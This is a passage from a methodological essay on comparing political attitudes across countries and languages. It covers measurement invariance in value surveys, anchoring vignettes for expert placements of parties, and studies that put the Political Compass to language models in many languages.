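| Women's role | Business ownership | 55.6 | 3.7 | 25.7 | 10.0 |

Positive correlations outnumbered negative ones for only one pair, sexual morality and business ownership, and only outside the post-communist countries. Norway, Australia and the United States were near the positive end for this pair, and Belarus, Serbia and Bulgaria were near the negative end.

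The conventional left-right pattern appeared mainly among people who follow politics closely in developed or culturally liberal countries, and even there the relationship between cultural and economic conservatism was weakly positive or flat. Malka and colleagues suggest that parties and news media present certain opinions as a package, which attentive citizens adopt. Personal circumstances seem to encourage the opposite combination of views. In the 2005–07 and 2010–14 survey waves, people who valued security and tradition and people with less education or income were more conservative on cultural questions and further left on economic ones. The data are correlational, so they do not establish that party messages cause the pattern.

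These correlations are weak partly because the measures are noisy. Within countries, the two welfare questions correlated at only 0.22 on average and the two sexual morality questions at 0.41, which implies reliabilities of about 0.36 and 0.58 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Corrected for this noise, the average correlation between the two attitudes in post-communist countries would be about -0.19 instead of the observed -0.088. Even then, a person's cultural views would predict their economic views poorly.

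For a test with a single left-right dimension, the reversal is a failure of configural invariance. Questions on abortion and business ownership cannot form the same dimension in Norway and Belarus if the correlation between the answers is positive in one country and negative in the other. A test with two axes, such as the Political Compass, avoids this problem because the factor model lets two dimensions correlate differently in each group while all loadings and intercepts stay equal. But the same quadrant then has a different political meaning in each country. A libertarian-left score matches a familiar political camp in Norway and a much less common mix of opinions in Belarus.

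Comparing the size of correlations between countries would require measures that are equally reliable in each country. The main claim of Malka and colleagues is only about whether the correlations are positive or negative. For that, it is enough that a higher score on each question indicates the same leaning in every country.

### Where people place themselves

Many surveys also ask respondents to place themselves on a numbered scale from left to right. This scale is a single item, and the usual invariance tests need several items per dimension. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, cites the political scientist Daniel Stegmueller's warning that with a single item, researchers can only assume equivalence between countries. They can still check what the answers are associated with in each country.

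In the 2002–03 round of the European Social Survey, Western Europeans who cared most about equality and the welfare of others tended to place themselves on the left, and those who valued conformity and tradition tended to place themselves on the right. In the post-communist countries surveyed, the same values explained little of where people placed themselves.

Malka and other psychologists found a similar divide in 51 nations in *Do needs for security and certainty predict cultural and economic conservatism?* (2014). Respondents who put conformity, security and tradition above independence and stimulation placed themselves further right, but only if they were highly engaged in politics. The link also appeared only in relatively developed nations and in nations outside Eastern Europe.

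Communist rule may explain the East European exception. It made state ownership and economic equality the established order, so people who value stability may support policies that a West European would call left-wing. People who call themselves "right-wing" could then mean that they support market reform, resist cultural change, or both. In less developed countries outside Europe, the label also appears to indicate little about these values, although the evidence there is thinner.

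Given these findings, a self-placement item in a scale of traditional values would have a clearly positive loading among politically engaged West Europeans and a loading close to zero in much of Eastern Europe. Metric invariance would fail, and so would configural invariance where the loading is close to zero. Intercepts could differ even between two countries with equal loadings, because people judge what counts as the centre by the parties they know.

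### Value scales in the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey

Scales with several items allow a direct test. The best-known dispute concerns the index of emancipative values, which the political scientist Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey questions to measure how strongly people want a life free from domination. It has twelve items in four groups:

- autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether they need not learn obedience
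- choice: whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable
- equality: whether women should have the same claim as men to education, jobs and political leadership
- voice: whether free speech and giving people more say should be national priorities

Like the social axis of the Political Compass, the index includes questions about abortion, homosexuality and obedience. Many studies of why some nations become democratic use the index's country averages.

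Alemán and Woods (2016) tested this index and related ones with data from 1981 to 2014. Sokolov reports that they concluded the value scales are mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few Western post-industrial societies. Their evidence on emancipative values was limited, because they used eleven of the twelve items and two of the four groups, and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them with a single country each. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes an earlier attempt with an older index of self-expression values, in which the models did not converge.

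Sokolov then tested all ten zones, using data from 2010 to 2014. Configural invariance failed. In every zone, at least one item had a loading below 0.3, negative or statistically insignificant. Sokolov had to drop the free speech item in five zones, and the item on men's priority for scarce jobs in three, before the software could fit a model. The three zones where the jobs item was dropped were all Western, so the problems were not limited to countries far from the index's origins.

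Only the three "choice" items had high loadings everywhere, and even they failed the conventional tests for metric and scalar invariance. Sokolov reports that the CFI fell from 1.000 in the configural model to 0.911 in the metric model and 0.557 in the scalar model, and both drops are far larger than the customary limit. A model with one dimension and three items always fits perfectly, so the CFI of 1.000 is not evidence of configural invariance.

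Sokolov concluded that "choice" is comparable across all countries in the survey, using an approximate Bayesian test that tolerates small differences between groups. His detailed results support a weaker claim. When he compared zones, the model fitted under a prior variance of 0.01 if the divorce or abortion item set the scale. If the homosexuality item set the scale, the model fitted only with a variance of 0.05, under which differences of up to about 0.44 in a loading or intercept count as normal. When he compared individual countries, the wave with the worst fit passed only after he freed the homosexuality item and removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

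The effect on country averages was moderate. In three of the four waves he compared, the raw averages for "choice" correlated with the adjusted ones at 0.91 to 0.94, and in the worst-fitting wave at 0.82. Researchers could still tell the most permissive countries from the most restrictive, but the order of countries with similar scores would depend on whether the averages were adjusted.

Results for the European Social Survey are somewhat better. Sokolov cites approximate Bayesian tests that supported comparing countries on attitudes to immigration and on universalism (the value placed on the welfare of all people). The tests found approximate scalar invariance, but among countries that are far more alike than those in the World Values Survey. Even among democracies, configural invariance held in only 19 of 32 countries for the World Values Survey's questions on political trust.

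### The defence of the emancipative values index

Leitgöb and colleagues regret that only a small share of comparative studies in sociology and political science test invariance. Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had led the World Values Survey for decades, argued in 2016 that the tests judge their indices by the wrong standard. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) objects that researchers disqualify an index for weak internal coherence even when it relates strongly to the things it should.

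In the factor model, an index is reflective, meaning that a position causes the answers and the items are interchangeable indicators of it. Welzel and Inglehart defend their index partly by saying that it is formative, meaning that the items define the index as exam marks define a grade average. The items in a formative index need not correlate in any country, so a failed factor model would not be evidence against it.

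Sokolov replies that if the next survey dropped one of the four groups of items, researchers would expect to estimate a country's missing score from the other three, which suggests that all four express one underlying attitude. But being able to estimate one part from the others doesn't prove that they share a cause. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines income, education and life expectancy, and researchers could estimate a country's life expectancy fairly well from the other two, yet few would say that a hidden trait causes all three. Sokolov's better argument is that a formative index inherits the errors in its parts. If a translation raises agreement with one item, it also raises the total, whatever the total is supposed to represent.

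The formative argument therefore supports comparing total scores across countries when the questions work alike in each one, even if the answers correlate differently. The intercepts must still be equal. The same applies to the Political Compass coordinate, which is also a fixed sum.

Welzel and Inglehart also say that their index describes societies, so how it behaves among individuals matters little. That argument would defend statements about national averages but not statements about what individuals in a country want. Sokolov points out that their theory needs both kinds of statement, because it explains democratisation by changes in what individuals value and how they then act.

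### Extreme averages and bounded scales

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues later argued in *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published online in 2021) that much non-invariance has an innocent explanation in the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the same end, the answers have little room to vary and therefore to correlate. For example, in the data of Malka and colleagues, the 2002 sample from Algeria averaged 0.944 on a sexual morality scale where 1 is the most conservative answer possible.

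The effect can be strong when answers are yes or no. Suppose that 95 percent of a country's respondents reject homosexuality and 50 percent reject divorce. Even if everyone who rejects divorce also rejects homosexuality, the two answers correlate at only 0.23. If half the respondents in another country reject each, the correlation can reach 1. A factor analysis of the raw answers could therefore find a weak loading in the first country even though respondents there understand both questions.

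Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. In the example, the attitudes behind the two answers could correlate perfectly despite the 0.23. Sokolov used such an estimator for the full index, so bounded scales are unlikely to explain all the failures he found. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintain in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, that the problem is an artefact, and offer a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration.

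The ordered model removes the distortion in principle, but when 95 percent of a sample of 1,000 give the same answer, the estimate depends on the other 50 people and will be imprecise. A weak loading in a near-unanimous country is therefore poor evidence that people there understand the question differently, and not a good reason to stop using such items to distinguish countries with opposite majorities. But this doesn't show that intercepts are equal, so it doesn't support fine comparisons of averages.

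The two camps nearly agree about the homosexuality item. In several Muslim-majority countries, answers to it correlated only weakly with answers about abortion and divorce. Sokolov attributes this to religious law, which treats homosexuality more severely than abortion or divorce, and notes that social pressure may lead tolerant respondents to hide their view. He still regards the low national averages as broadly accurate, because tolerance in these countries is in fact low.

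### Correlations with the outside world

Welzel and colleagues would judge an index mainly by how well it correlates with measures outside it. Welzel and Inglehart reported that their value measures account for 60 to 80 percent of the differences between about 100 countries in indicators of development, cultural heritage and the quality of institutions. They argued that an index full of errors could hardly do so, since averaging over a national sample cancels out individual mistakes.

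Sokolov answers that averaging does not remove errors shared by everyone in a country, such as those caused by a poor translation or a national habit of choosing extreme options. Such an error acts like a shift in the country's intercept. If people in two countries agree equally with a statement, but those in one country prefer "strongly agree" and those in the other prefer "agree", their averages could differ by almost a full point on a four-point scale.

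If the same habit affects two survey measures, it also inflates the correlation between their country averages. Sokolov checked this for "choice" and the share of citizens willing to fight for their country. The correlation was -0.50 with raw averages and -0.44 after he corrected "choice" for measurement error. This small change favours Welzel's side for these items. Sokolov suspects that the other parts of the index contain more error, but he could not estimate how much without configural invariance.

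Meuleman and colleagues object that external validation is circular, because correlating country averages with anything already assumes that the averages are comparable. The objection is right in principle but overstated for some cases. If the error that a country's respondents share is unrelated to the outside indicator, the squared correlation between the indicator and the country averages cannot exceed the share of variation in those averages that reflects genuine differences. An index that explains 70 percent of the variation in an independent statistic could then owe at most 30 percent of its own variation to such error. This assumption is strong, because education and wealth may themselves change how people use answer scales. If they do, the correlation sets no limit on the error.

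Even under the favourable assumption, error could account for 30 percent of the variance in country averages, and the typical error would then be more than half the standard deviation between countries. External correlations therefore support worldwide patterns and comparisons between countries with very different averages, but not the ranking of countries with similar ones.

Some psychologists extend this approach into a general alternative to invariance testing. Before looking at the data, the researcher lists the outside facts that a scale should correlate with if it works, and then checks whether it does. One test case is an eight-item scale, answered in 30 countries, of how fair and legitimate people find their country's social and political system. The scale failed scalar invariance, and the alignment method identified 52 percent of its loadings and intercepts as non-invariant. Alignment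 also reduced the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and placed Türkiye, Serbia and Greece, which had some of the lowest raw scores, slightly above India.

The raw scores correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good governance, more strongly than the aligned scores did, which suggests that alignment removed real differences along with any bias. But more than half of the parameters were flagged, which is far outside the conditions for which statisticians recommend alignment, so its poor result is weak evidence against invariance testing in general. India also had high raw scores despite low governance ratings, and the correlation alone cannot show whether Indians really see their system as fair or use the scale differently. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on this proposal, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison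 but questions whether correlations between country scores and outside indices can separate real differences from bias.

The approach also needs many groups, because two countries differ in so many ways that any gap between their scores will match some other difference between them. A researcher who compares a chatbot's scores in English and French has only two groups, and has no official statistic on the chatbot's politics to check the scores against.

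### Comparisons without invariance

Some psychometricians defend the more radical view that invariance was never a precondition for comparing groups. They point out that scalar invariance holds exactly when the gap between two groups, after adjustment for loadings, is the same on every item. When the gap varies, an average gap still exists, just as a drug has an average effect even though it helps some patients more than others.

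Partial invariance, by contrast, sets the unusual gap aside. In the earlier three-item example, only one item drew higher answers in French, and treating it as an exception removed the difference between the languages. This is the right result if a translator made the statement milder, but if French speakers hold a stronger view on that issue, it discards a real political difference. The answers are the same in both cases, so fit indices cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

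Partial invariance has a further drawback when a study compares more than two countries. The analyst may exempt one item in Poland and another in Austria, so Germany's comparison with Poland effectively uses different questions from its comparison with Austria. A plain average over a fixed questionnaire at least uses the same questions for every pair of countries.

This argument holds for descriptive statements about a specific questionnaire. For example, GPT-5.2 had a lower economic score on the French version of the Political Compass, and no invariance test could overturn that fact. The argument does not extend to the claim that the model's position in French is further left. The psychometricians who reject invariance as a precondition still require equivalent translations, and they want researchers to show this equivalence with something other than a fit statistic.

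## Expert placement of parties and the joining of national scales

Political scientists who compare parties across countries face the same problem as researchers who compare citizens, but they have collected more evidence from outside the questionnaire. They ask experts in every country to rate the same few fictional parties and use those ratings to line up the national scales. People who evaluate language models can use both the method and the resulting party positions, which can serve as reference points.

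### Where party positions come from

In an expert survey, political scientists place the parties of a country they study on numbered scales, and each party's position is the average of their answers. The standard source for Europe is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which began in 1999 with 143 parties in 14 West European countries, according to Princeton University's *Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES)*. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest wave, in which 609 experts placed 279 parties in the autumn of 2024. Sister surveys cover the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Latin America. *Revisiting party system structuration in Latin America and Europe* (Martínez-Gallardo, de la Cerda and colleagues, 2022) uses the Latin American data to compare party systems in the two regions.

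The survey has three broad scales, each from 0 to 10. The first measures a party's overall left-right position. The economic scale runs from an active role for government to privatisation, lower taxes and a leaner welfare state. The social-cultural scale, known as GAL-TAN, runs from "green, alternative, libertarian" to "traditional, authoritarian, nationalist". Parties that share a label can differ on the economic scale. Among radical-right parties, Rovny and colleagues describe France's Rassemblement National as vaguely centre-left on economics, and Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD as right-wing.

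Three other datasets reach further back or cover more countries:

| Dataset | Source of the positions | Coverage | Left-right scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapel Hill, 2024 | Experts | 31 European countries | 0 to 10 |
| Manifesto Project | Hand-coded election programmes | Over 50 countries, since 1945 | -100 to +100 |
| Global Party Survey | Experts | Over 160 countries, 2019 | 0 to 10 |
| V-Party | Experts | About 170 countries, since 1970 | 0 to 6 |

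Experts can draw on everything they know about a party, including its conduct in office, but nobody can trace a score back to particular evidence. In *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties*, Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues (2023) point out that experts generally get no instructions on how to turn a policy into a number, and that they cannot reliably place parties as they stood decades ago. The second problem is a concern for V-Party's older elections. V-Party does at least combine its ratings using a statistical model that estimates each expert's reliability and use of the scale, whereas Chapel Hill publishes plain averages.

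The Manifesto Project derives party positions from manifestos, which avoids the question of what experts have in mind. Its coders split each manifesto into short statements and assign every statement to a category in a common scheme. The project's left-right index (often called "rile") is the percentage of statements in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones. The index therefore mixes position with emphasis. Suppose 30 percent of a party's statements count as right-wing and 10 percent as left-wing, for a score of +20. If the party doubles the length of its manifesto with material that falls in neither group of categories, its score drops to +10 without any change of policy. Corti and Siraj (2026) note in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* that earlier research found a bias towards the centre in manifesto-based positions. Manifestos are also campaign documents, and parties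 leave awkward subjects out of them.

### Whether a 7 in Sweden is a 7 in Poland

*Anchoring the Experts* (2014) examines whether an expert score of 7 means the same thing in Sweden as in the United Kingdom. The comparison is at least as doubtful between Sweden and Poland. A Swedish expert might give a 7 to a party that wants to trim a large welfare state, while a Polish expert might reserve it for one that wants a flat tax and private hospitals.

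The raw ratings are not enough to put Swedish and Polish parties on a common scale, because Swedish experts rate only Swedish parties and Polish experts only Polish ones. If all Swedish experts placed parties one point too far right, their ratings would look the same as if the parties really were one point further right. This is the problem of the missing zero again, and agreement among the Swedish experts does not solve it.

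### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King and colleagues introduced a solution to political science in 2004. In their best-known case, which Bakker, Jolly and colleagues (2014) retell in *The European Common Space*, survey respondents in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ranged from "no say" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported considerably more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexico was the freer country by the usual ratings.

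The researchers therefore added anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people with more or less influence over their government. The method has three steps:

1. Every respondent in every country reads the same descriptions.
2. Respondents rate the fictional people on the same scale that they use for themselves.
3. The analyst replaces each respondent's raw answer with its position relative to that respondent's own ratings of the fictional people.

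Suppose a Chinese respondent chooses "some say" for herself and "a lot of say" for a fictional villager, while a Mexican respondent chooses "little say" for herself and "no say" for the same villager. The Chinese respondent's raw answer is higher, but she rated herself below the villager, while the Mexican respondent rated herself above. When King and colleagues adjusted self-ratings across the whole survey by comparing them with ratings of fictional people, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

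The correction assumes that respondents apply the same standard to the fictional people as to themselves, and that they all understand a given description as the same level of the construct. Survey researchers call the second assumption vignette equivalence.

The 2010 Chapel Hill survey included three fictional parties. The first favoured market regulation and steeply progressive taxes, the second favoured a safety net with spending cuts instead of new taxes, and the third favoured small government and privatisation. Nearly 89 percent of the experts put them in the intended left-to-right order, and another 10 percent deviated from it once. Greek experts on average saw no difference between the two rightmost parties, so Bakker and colleagues left Greece out.

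The consistent order in which experts placed the vignette parties has been treated as evidence of vignette equivalence. This evidence is weak, because two groups of experts can agree on the order while one places the middle party a full point further left.

### Shift and stretch

Comparing ranks makes poor use of a 0-to-10 scale. With three vignettes, a party can only fall below, level with or above each of them, which gives seven possible positions. For finer estimates, researchers turn to a method that John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey published in 1977 for American voters who disagreed about where presidential candidates stood. In current notation it is

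$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta_i X_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is expert $i$'s placement of party $j$, $X_j$ is the party's position on the common scale and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. The shift $\alpha_i$ is positive if the expert places all parties too far right. The stretch $\beta_i$ is above 1 if the expert exaggerates the distances between them.

This is the linear factor model with parties as respondents and experts as items, so an expert's shift corresponds to an intercept and the stretch to a loading. Raw placements are comparable across countries when national groups of experts have the same average shift and stretch. The model can separate an expert's shift from the parties' real positions only if experts from different countries have rated some of the same things, and the vignettes provide that overlap.

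Bakker and colleagues used an extension of the method that allows missing ratings to place 118 parties from 14 countries on one economic scale. A single dimension accounted for about 87 percent of the variance in the placements. The order of parties within each country hardly changed, and the lowest rank correlation was 0.81. This is reassuring about the calculation, but it does not show that the placements are comparable across countries, because a shift or stretch shared by all of a country's experts would not change the order of its parties.

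The common scale correlated at 0.85 with voters' placements of the same parties but at only 0.51 with the Manifesto Project's index. Both measure general rather than economic left-right, so the difference in construct cannot explain why the manifesto index's correlation was so much weaker.

The largest application, *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), covers 434 parties in 48 countries across Europe, the Americas, Australia and Israel, and estimates the shift and stretch of 666 experts. Party positions on its scale have a standard deviation of 0.81. Latin American experts had an average shift of +0.09 and North American experts had an average shift of -0.14, so the two regions' scales are 0.23 apart, more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Israeli experts had the highest stretch, at 1.17, so a placement of 1.0 by an average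 Israeli expert becomes 0.85 after correction. Australian experts had the lowest, at 0.95. Differences between regions were much larger than differences between countries within a region.

Raw and corrected party positions correlated at 0.992, which de la Cerda and colleagues take as a sign of broad agreement about what economic left and right mean. This somewhat overstates the quality of the raw data. Parties within a country are usually far apart, so a correlation across 434 of them barely changes when an error moves all the parties of one country together. The sizes of the corrections are more informative. They averaged 2.2 percent of the scale's range and reached 9.9 percent for the most affected party, which would be about 0.4 and 2 points on a scale as long as the Political Compass. GPT-5.2's French and English economic scores differ by 1.7 points, less than the largest correction,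 so such errors could matter a good deal when comparing one chatbot's scores across languages, even if they scarcely affect the ranking of Europe's parties.

American parties moved to the right after correction, especially the Democrats, and Latin American parties moved to the left. The American shift is due in large part to one vignette, which describes a party that supports welfare policies and social investment within a market economy. North American experts placed this party considerably further left than other experts did. The model necessarily treated this as a shift in scale use, because it assumes vignette equivalence and confines the left-wing and right-wing vignettes to narrow intervals near -1.25 and +1.25. But American experts may have imagined a different party when they read the description, in which case part of the correction is an error.

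The social-cultural scale is less comparable across countries than the economic one. Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022), in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, report that different issues form its core in different countries. Correcting for shift and stretch cannot fix this, because the correction assumes that experts are using the same dimension in different ways. Within the European Union, the distortion that the method could detect was still small, though larger than on the economic scale, as de la Cerda and colleagues noted in a 2023 draft of their study. Comparisons between a chatbot and political parties are therefore more reliable on taxes and regulation than on the issues behind the social axis of the Political Compass.

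### Linking the United States to Europe

Real parties can also join two scales if the same person knows both countries. Struthers, Hare and Bakker (2019), in *Bridging the pond*, recruited political scientists who live in the United States but study Britain, France or Germany. These "transatlantic" experts placed the parties of their European country as well as the Democrats, the Republicans, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. Specialists in American politics placed only the American parties and politicians. Struthers and colleagues were optimistic about using transatlantic experts to link the two continents.

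Struthers and colleagues' sample was too small, however, to rule out modest differences. In their simulations, a half-point disagreement between the two groups about the Democrats' economic position would have been statistically significant only 27 percent of the time, and a one-point disagreement 64 percent of the time.

All participants also rated fictional parties, and these ratings illustrate how two anchors can join two scales. The table gives the average economic placements by experts on American politics and by transatlantic experts on Germany.

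| Fictional party | Experts on the US | Experts on Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution and regulation | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Welfare state in a market economy | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Small government | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Take the outer two parties as anchors and assume that each group sees them in the same place. A straight line through the two pairs of ratings then converts American placements into German ones:

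$$b = \frac{8.0 - 1.8}{7.9 - 2.5} \approx 1.15, \qquad a = 1.8 - 2.5\,b \approx -1.07$$

A party that the American specialists place at 5 moves to -1.07 + 1.15 × 5, or about 4.7, on the German scale. With exactly two anchors the line always fits perfectly, so the fit cannot reveal a bad anchor.

The remaining fictional party provides a check on the line, which converts the party's American rating of 3.6 to 3.1. The experts on Germany put it at 4.7, so the conversion increases the disagreement from 1.1 points to 1.6. This is unlikely to be chance, because the experts on Britain and France also gave this party an average of 4.7.

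The converted score depends heavily on the choice of anchors. If the welfare-state party replaces the redistributive one as an anchor, the American 5 becomes 5.8 instead of 4.7. If those two parties are the anchors, it becomes 8.4, because the line is extended far beyond two points that are close together.

The vignette describes a "social market economy", a phrase German Christian Democrats have long used to sum up their programme. A specialist on Germany will recognise a mainstream party, whereas a specialist on the United States may notice mainly the support for a welfare state. All four groups of experts nevertheless put the three fictional parties in the same order, so the test that Bakker and colleagues used would not have detected any problem.

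### A national centre or a common one

Even a perfectly joined scale does not say where the centre is. An evaluator can measure a chatbot's distance from the centre of a particular country,

$$d_g = x - c_g$$

where $x$ is the chatbot's position on the common scale and $c_g$ is, for example, the average position of country $g$'s parties, weighted by votes. Or the evaluator can choose one centre for all countries. A chatbot that stays at 5 is one point to the left in a country where the parties average 6, and one point to the right where they average 4. A chatbot that matched the national average everywhere would look neutral in each country while expressing different policies in each. No chatbot can be at both centres unless the national averages coincide.

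Rovny and colleagues describe Poland's Law and Justice and Hungary's Fidesz, both large conservative parties, as economically left-leaning. A chatbot with moderately left-wing economic views would therefore agree on economic policy with the main conservative party in Poland, but with the Democrats in the United States.

Corti and Siraj scored the environmental policies in manifestos from the 2024 European election from 0 to 5, with higher scores for greener ones. The greenest parties mostly scored between 4.2 and 4.7, Germany's AfD 1.65 and Spain's Vox 0.20. If 4.5 stands for the green end in both countries, the midpoint of the range is about 3.1 in Germany and 2.4 in Spain. The German liberal party, the FDP, scored 2.6, which puts it in the less green half of the German range, but the same manifesto would fall in the greener half in Spain. The Spanish midpoint is uncertain because the Vox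 document was truncated or very short. A single extreme party can also move the midpoint, which is a weakness of using national centres.

Whether an evaluator should use a national centre or a common scale depends on the claim. An evaluator needs the French centre to show that a chatbot favours one side in French politics, but needs a common scale to show that it expresses more left-wing policies in French than in English. Measuring each language's answers from a different national centre would distort that comparison. Using a national centre also requires choosing a country, and a prompt in Spanish does not specify one.

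### Language models as raters of parties

Expert surveys are slow and expensive, and researchers have begun to ask language models for party positions instead. The models act here as judges of parties, whereas in a political probe they are the subject. One approach gives the model two party names and asks which party is more right-wing. A statistical model, Bradley-Terry, then turns many such choices into scores by assuming that

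$$P(j \text{ is to the right of } k) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{e^{\theta_j} + e^{\theta_k}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the position of party $j$. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated a study of this kind on European parties from 1979 to 2019. JEV, a commercial model that returns choices instead of text, agreed with human benchmarks better than GPT-3.5 had in the original, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did almost as well as JEV.

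The models were given only the parties' names, so their placements relied on what they had learned about the parties in training. The Chapel Hill data are free to download, so the training data may have included some of the expert scores. High agreement with the survey therefore does not guarantee accuracy for a party that the survey has never covered.

Corti and Siraj had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 41 manifestos sentence by sentence, then compared the results for 25 of the parties with the 2024 Chapel Hill survey. The rank correlations were 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate change. But the models rated parties as greener than experts did, by 0.74 and 0.83 points on a 0-to-5 scale, or roughly one and a half points on the survey's own scale.

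Corti and Siraj attribute most of this to the difference between what parties promise and what they do. Some of it must come from the models, because for the same sentences, Claude's average bias on environmental protection was +0.48 and that of the other two was +0.87. The models were told to ignore party identity, but each batch of sentences came with the party's acronym, so prior knowledge may also have helped them get the order right. Positions like these are good enough to rank parties, but would mislead anyone who used them to locate a centre.

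The need is greatest where experts are few. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) used nine models from eight laboratories to place 80 parties from the Middle East and North Africa on up to 16 scales from -10 to +10. The models' placements agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Individual models still differed by about two points on a typical placement.

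One of the widest disagreements concerned Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the movement that overthrew the Assad government in Syria and then took power. On a scale of support for the regime, five models put it at -9 or -10 and four between +7 and +8. Their explanations cited the same facts, but some models had taken "the regime" to mean the Assad government and others the new one. Averaging the scores would have produced a moderate position that no model had given.

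Other scales do not mean the same thing across the region. Gara notes that alignment with the West is a basic strategic assumption for an Israeli party but a contested choice for an Arab one. He leaves a cell blank when a scale does not apply to a party, because a zero would count as a centrist position and pull averages towards the middle.

Gara states that agreement among models does not establish accuracy. Models learn from overlapping texts, so nine of them can share an error, just as all the experts in one country can shift their placements in the same direction. When one model scored parties from cited documents instead of from memory, its placements moved by more than the typical difference between two models. Human ratings that could settle whether the models' placements are accurate are planned but not yet in the data.

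Shared errors become a more serious problem if researchers use party positions estimated by language models to judge the politics of models, for instance by comparing a chatbot's votes with those of parties. Suppose a chatbot's position is 4 and the true centre of a country's parties is 5, so the chatbot leans one point to the left. If the texts that shaped the chatbot's views also lead the rating models to place every party one point too far left, the estimated centre is 4 and the chatbot appears to have no lean.

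The error could also go the other way. De la Cerda and colleagues found that right-wing experts place parties slightly further left than other experts do, which implies that left-wing experts place them slightly further right. If left-leaning models rate parties the same way, the estimated centre will be too far right and the chatbot's lean will look larger than it is. The effect was small among human experts, and nobody has measured it for models.

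Rovny and colleagues observe that researchers still validate model-made positions against the Chapel Hill survey. Where human placements exist, an evaluator can use them directly and avoid using model output to evaluate a model. Most of the parties in Gara's data have no human placements, so a chatbot's distance from a Lebanese party would be the difference between one model's output and the pooled output of nine others.

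## The same questionnaire given to models in many languages

Most multilingual tests of language models translate one questionnaire and compare the scores. Four such surveys report that a model's score depends heavily on the prompt language, but a careful study of five Western European languages found almost no effect.

Newer models have since replaced all those tested in these studies, which include OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 family, Mistral's Mixtral and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The newest models with published scores, Alibaba's Qwen3 family, date from April 2025. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the political leanings of current chatbots, but the reasons the studies disagree apply to tests of any model.

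### Large shifts with the prompt language

In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to 15 models in 33 languages, the official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. They translated the statements, instructions and answer options with Google Translate. For each statement, they collected up to five valid answers and kept the most frequent one. They also ran an English version that assigned the model a nationality ("As an Italian citizen"), and a version that combined a nationality with one of the country's languages.

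They measured the spread of the scores as the average distance between a model's coordinates and the centre of all its coordinates in that version.

| Version of the test | Average distance from the centre | Average economic score | Average social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, with a nationality | 1.24 | -3.14 | -3.21 |
| Other languages and English, no nationality | 3.15 | -1.24 | -1.93 |
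| Nationality and matching language | 3.00 | -2.01 | -2.40 |

Scores varied about two and a half times as much across languages as across nationalities. But the comparison is uneven, because assigning a nationality adds only a few words to the English test, while changing the language replaces every statement and answer option. The figure of 3.15 for languages therefore includes the effects of any translation faults. Nationality also had some strong effects that the averages don't show. In English, GPT-4o's economic score was -4.25 whether it was assigned British or Egyptian citizenship, but its social score was -4.87 as a Briton and -1.38 as an Egyptian.

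In Thai, all the models answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, and Helwe and colleagues suspect the translation is at fault. Those answers score well into the authoritarian range, so anyone who saw only the coordinates would conclude that models from five companies all become authoritarian in Thai.

Thai alone does not account for the spread, since leaving out Thai for a model with 25 languages would lower an average distance of 3.15 by only about 0.1. Other languages may contain smaller, harder-to-notice faults of the same kind. The models also differed in the languages they completed, because Helwe and colleagues dropped a language for any model that failed to answer even one statement in it. GPT-4o completed 25 of the 33 languages and Mistral 7B only 14.

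Gurgurov and colleagues used the test's official versions in 14 languages rather than machine-translating the statements. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse families, with 11 wordings of the instruction that precedes each statement. They then compared the resulting 11 scores per model and language for all 91 pairs of languages. On the social axis, the number of pairs with a significant difference ranged from 16 for Qwen3-8B to 53 for Aya Expanse 32B. On the economic axis, it ranged from 2 for Llama 3.1 8B to 44 for Aya Expanse 32B.

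For many language pairs, such as English and Slovenian in Llama 3.1 70B, the corrected p-value is about 0.007. That is roughly the lowest value the test can produce with 11 scores per language, so the two sets of scores did not overlap. The wording of the instruction clearly doesn't explain such a gap. But all 11 versions of the prompt contain the same translated statements, so a loosely translated statement would shift all 11 scores, and the result would look just as significant.

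Missing answers can also distort scores. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to about 29 of the 62 statements in Russian and 27 in Spanish, compared with fewer than one in English. If a missing answer adds nothing to the sum, the economic and social scores move towards the constants in the scoring formula, 0.38 and 2.41 respectively. A left-libertarian model that often fails to answer would then look centrist on economics and mildly authoritarian.

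### Free answers scored by a classifier

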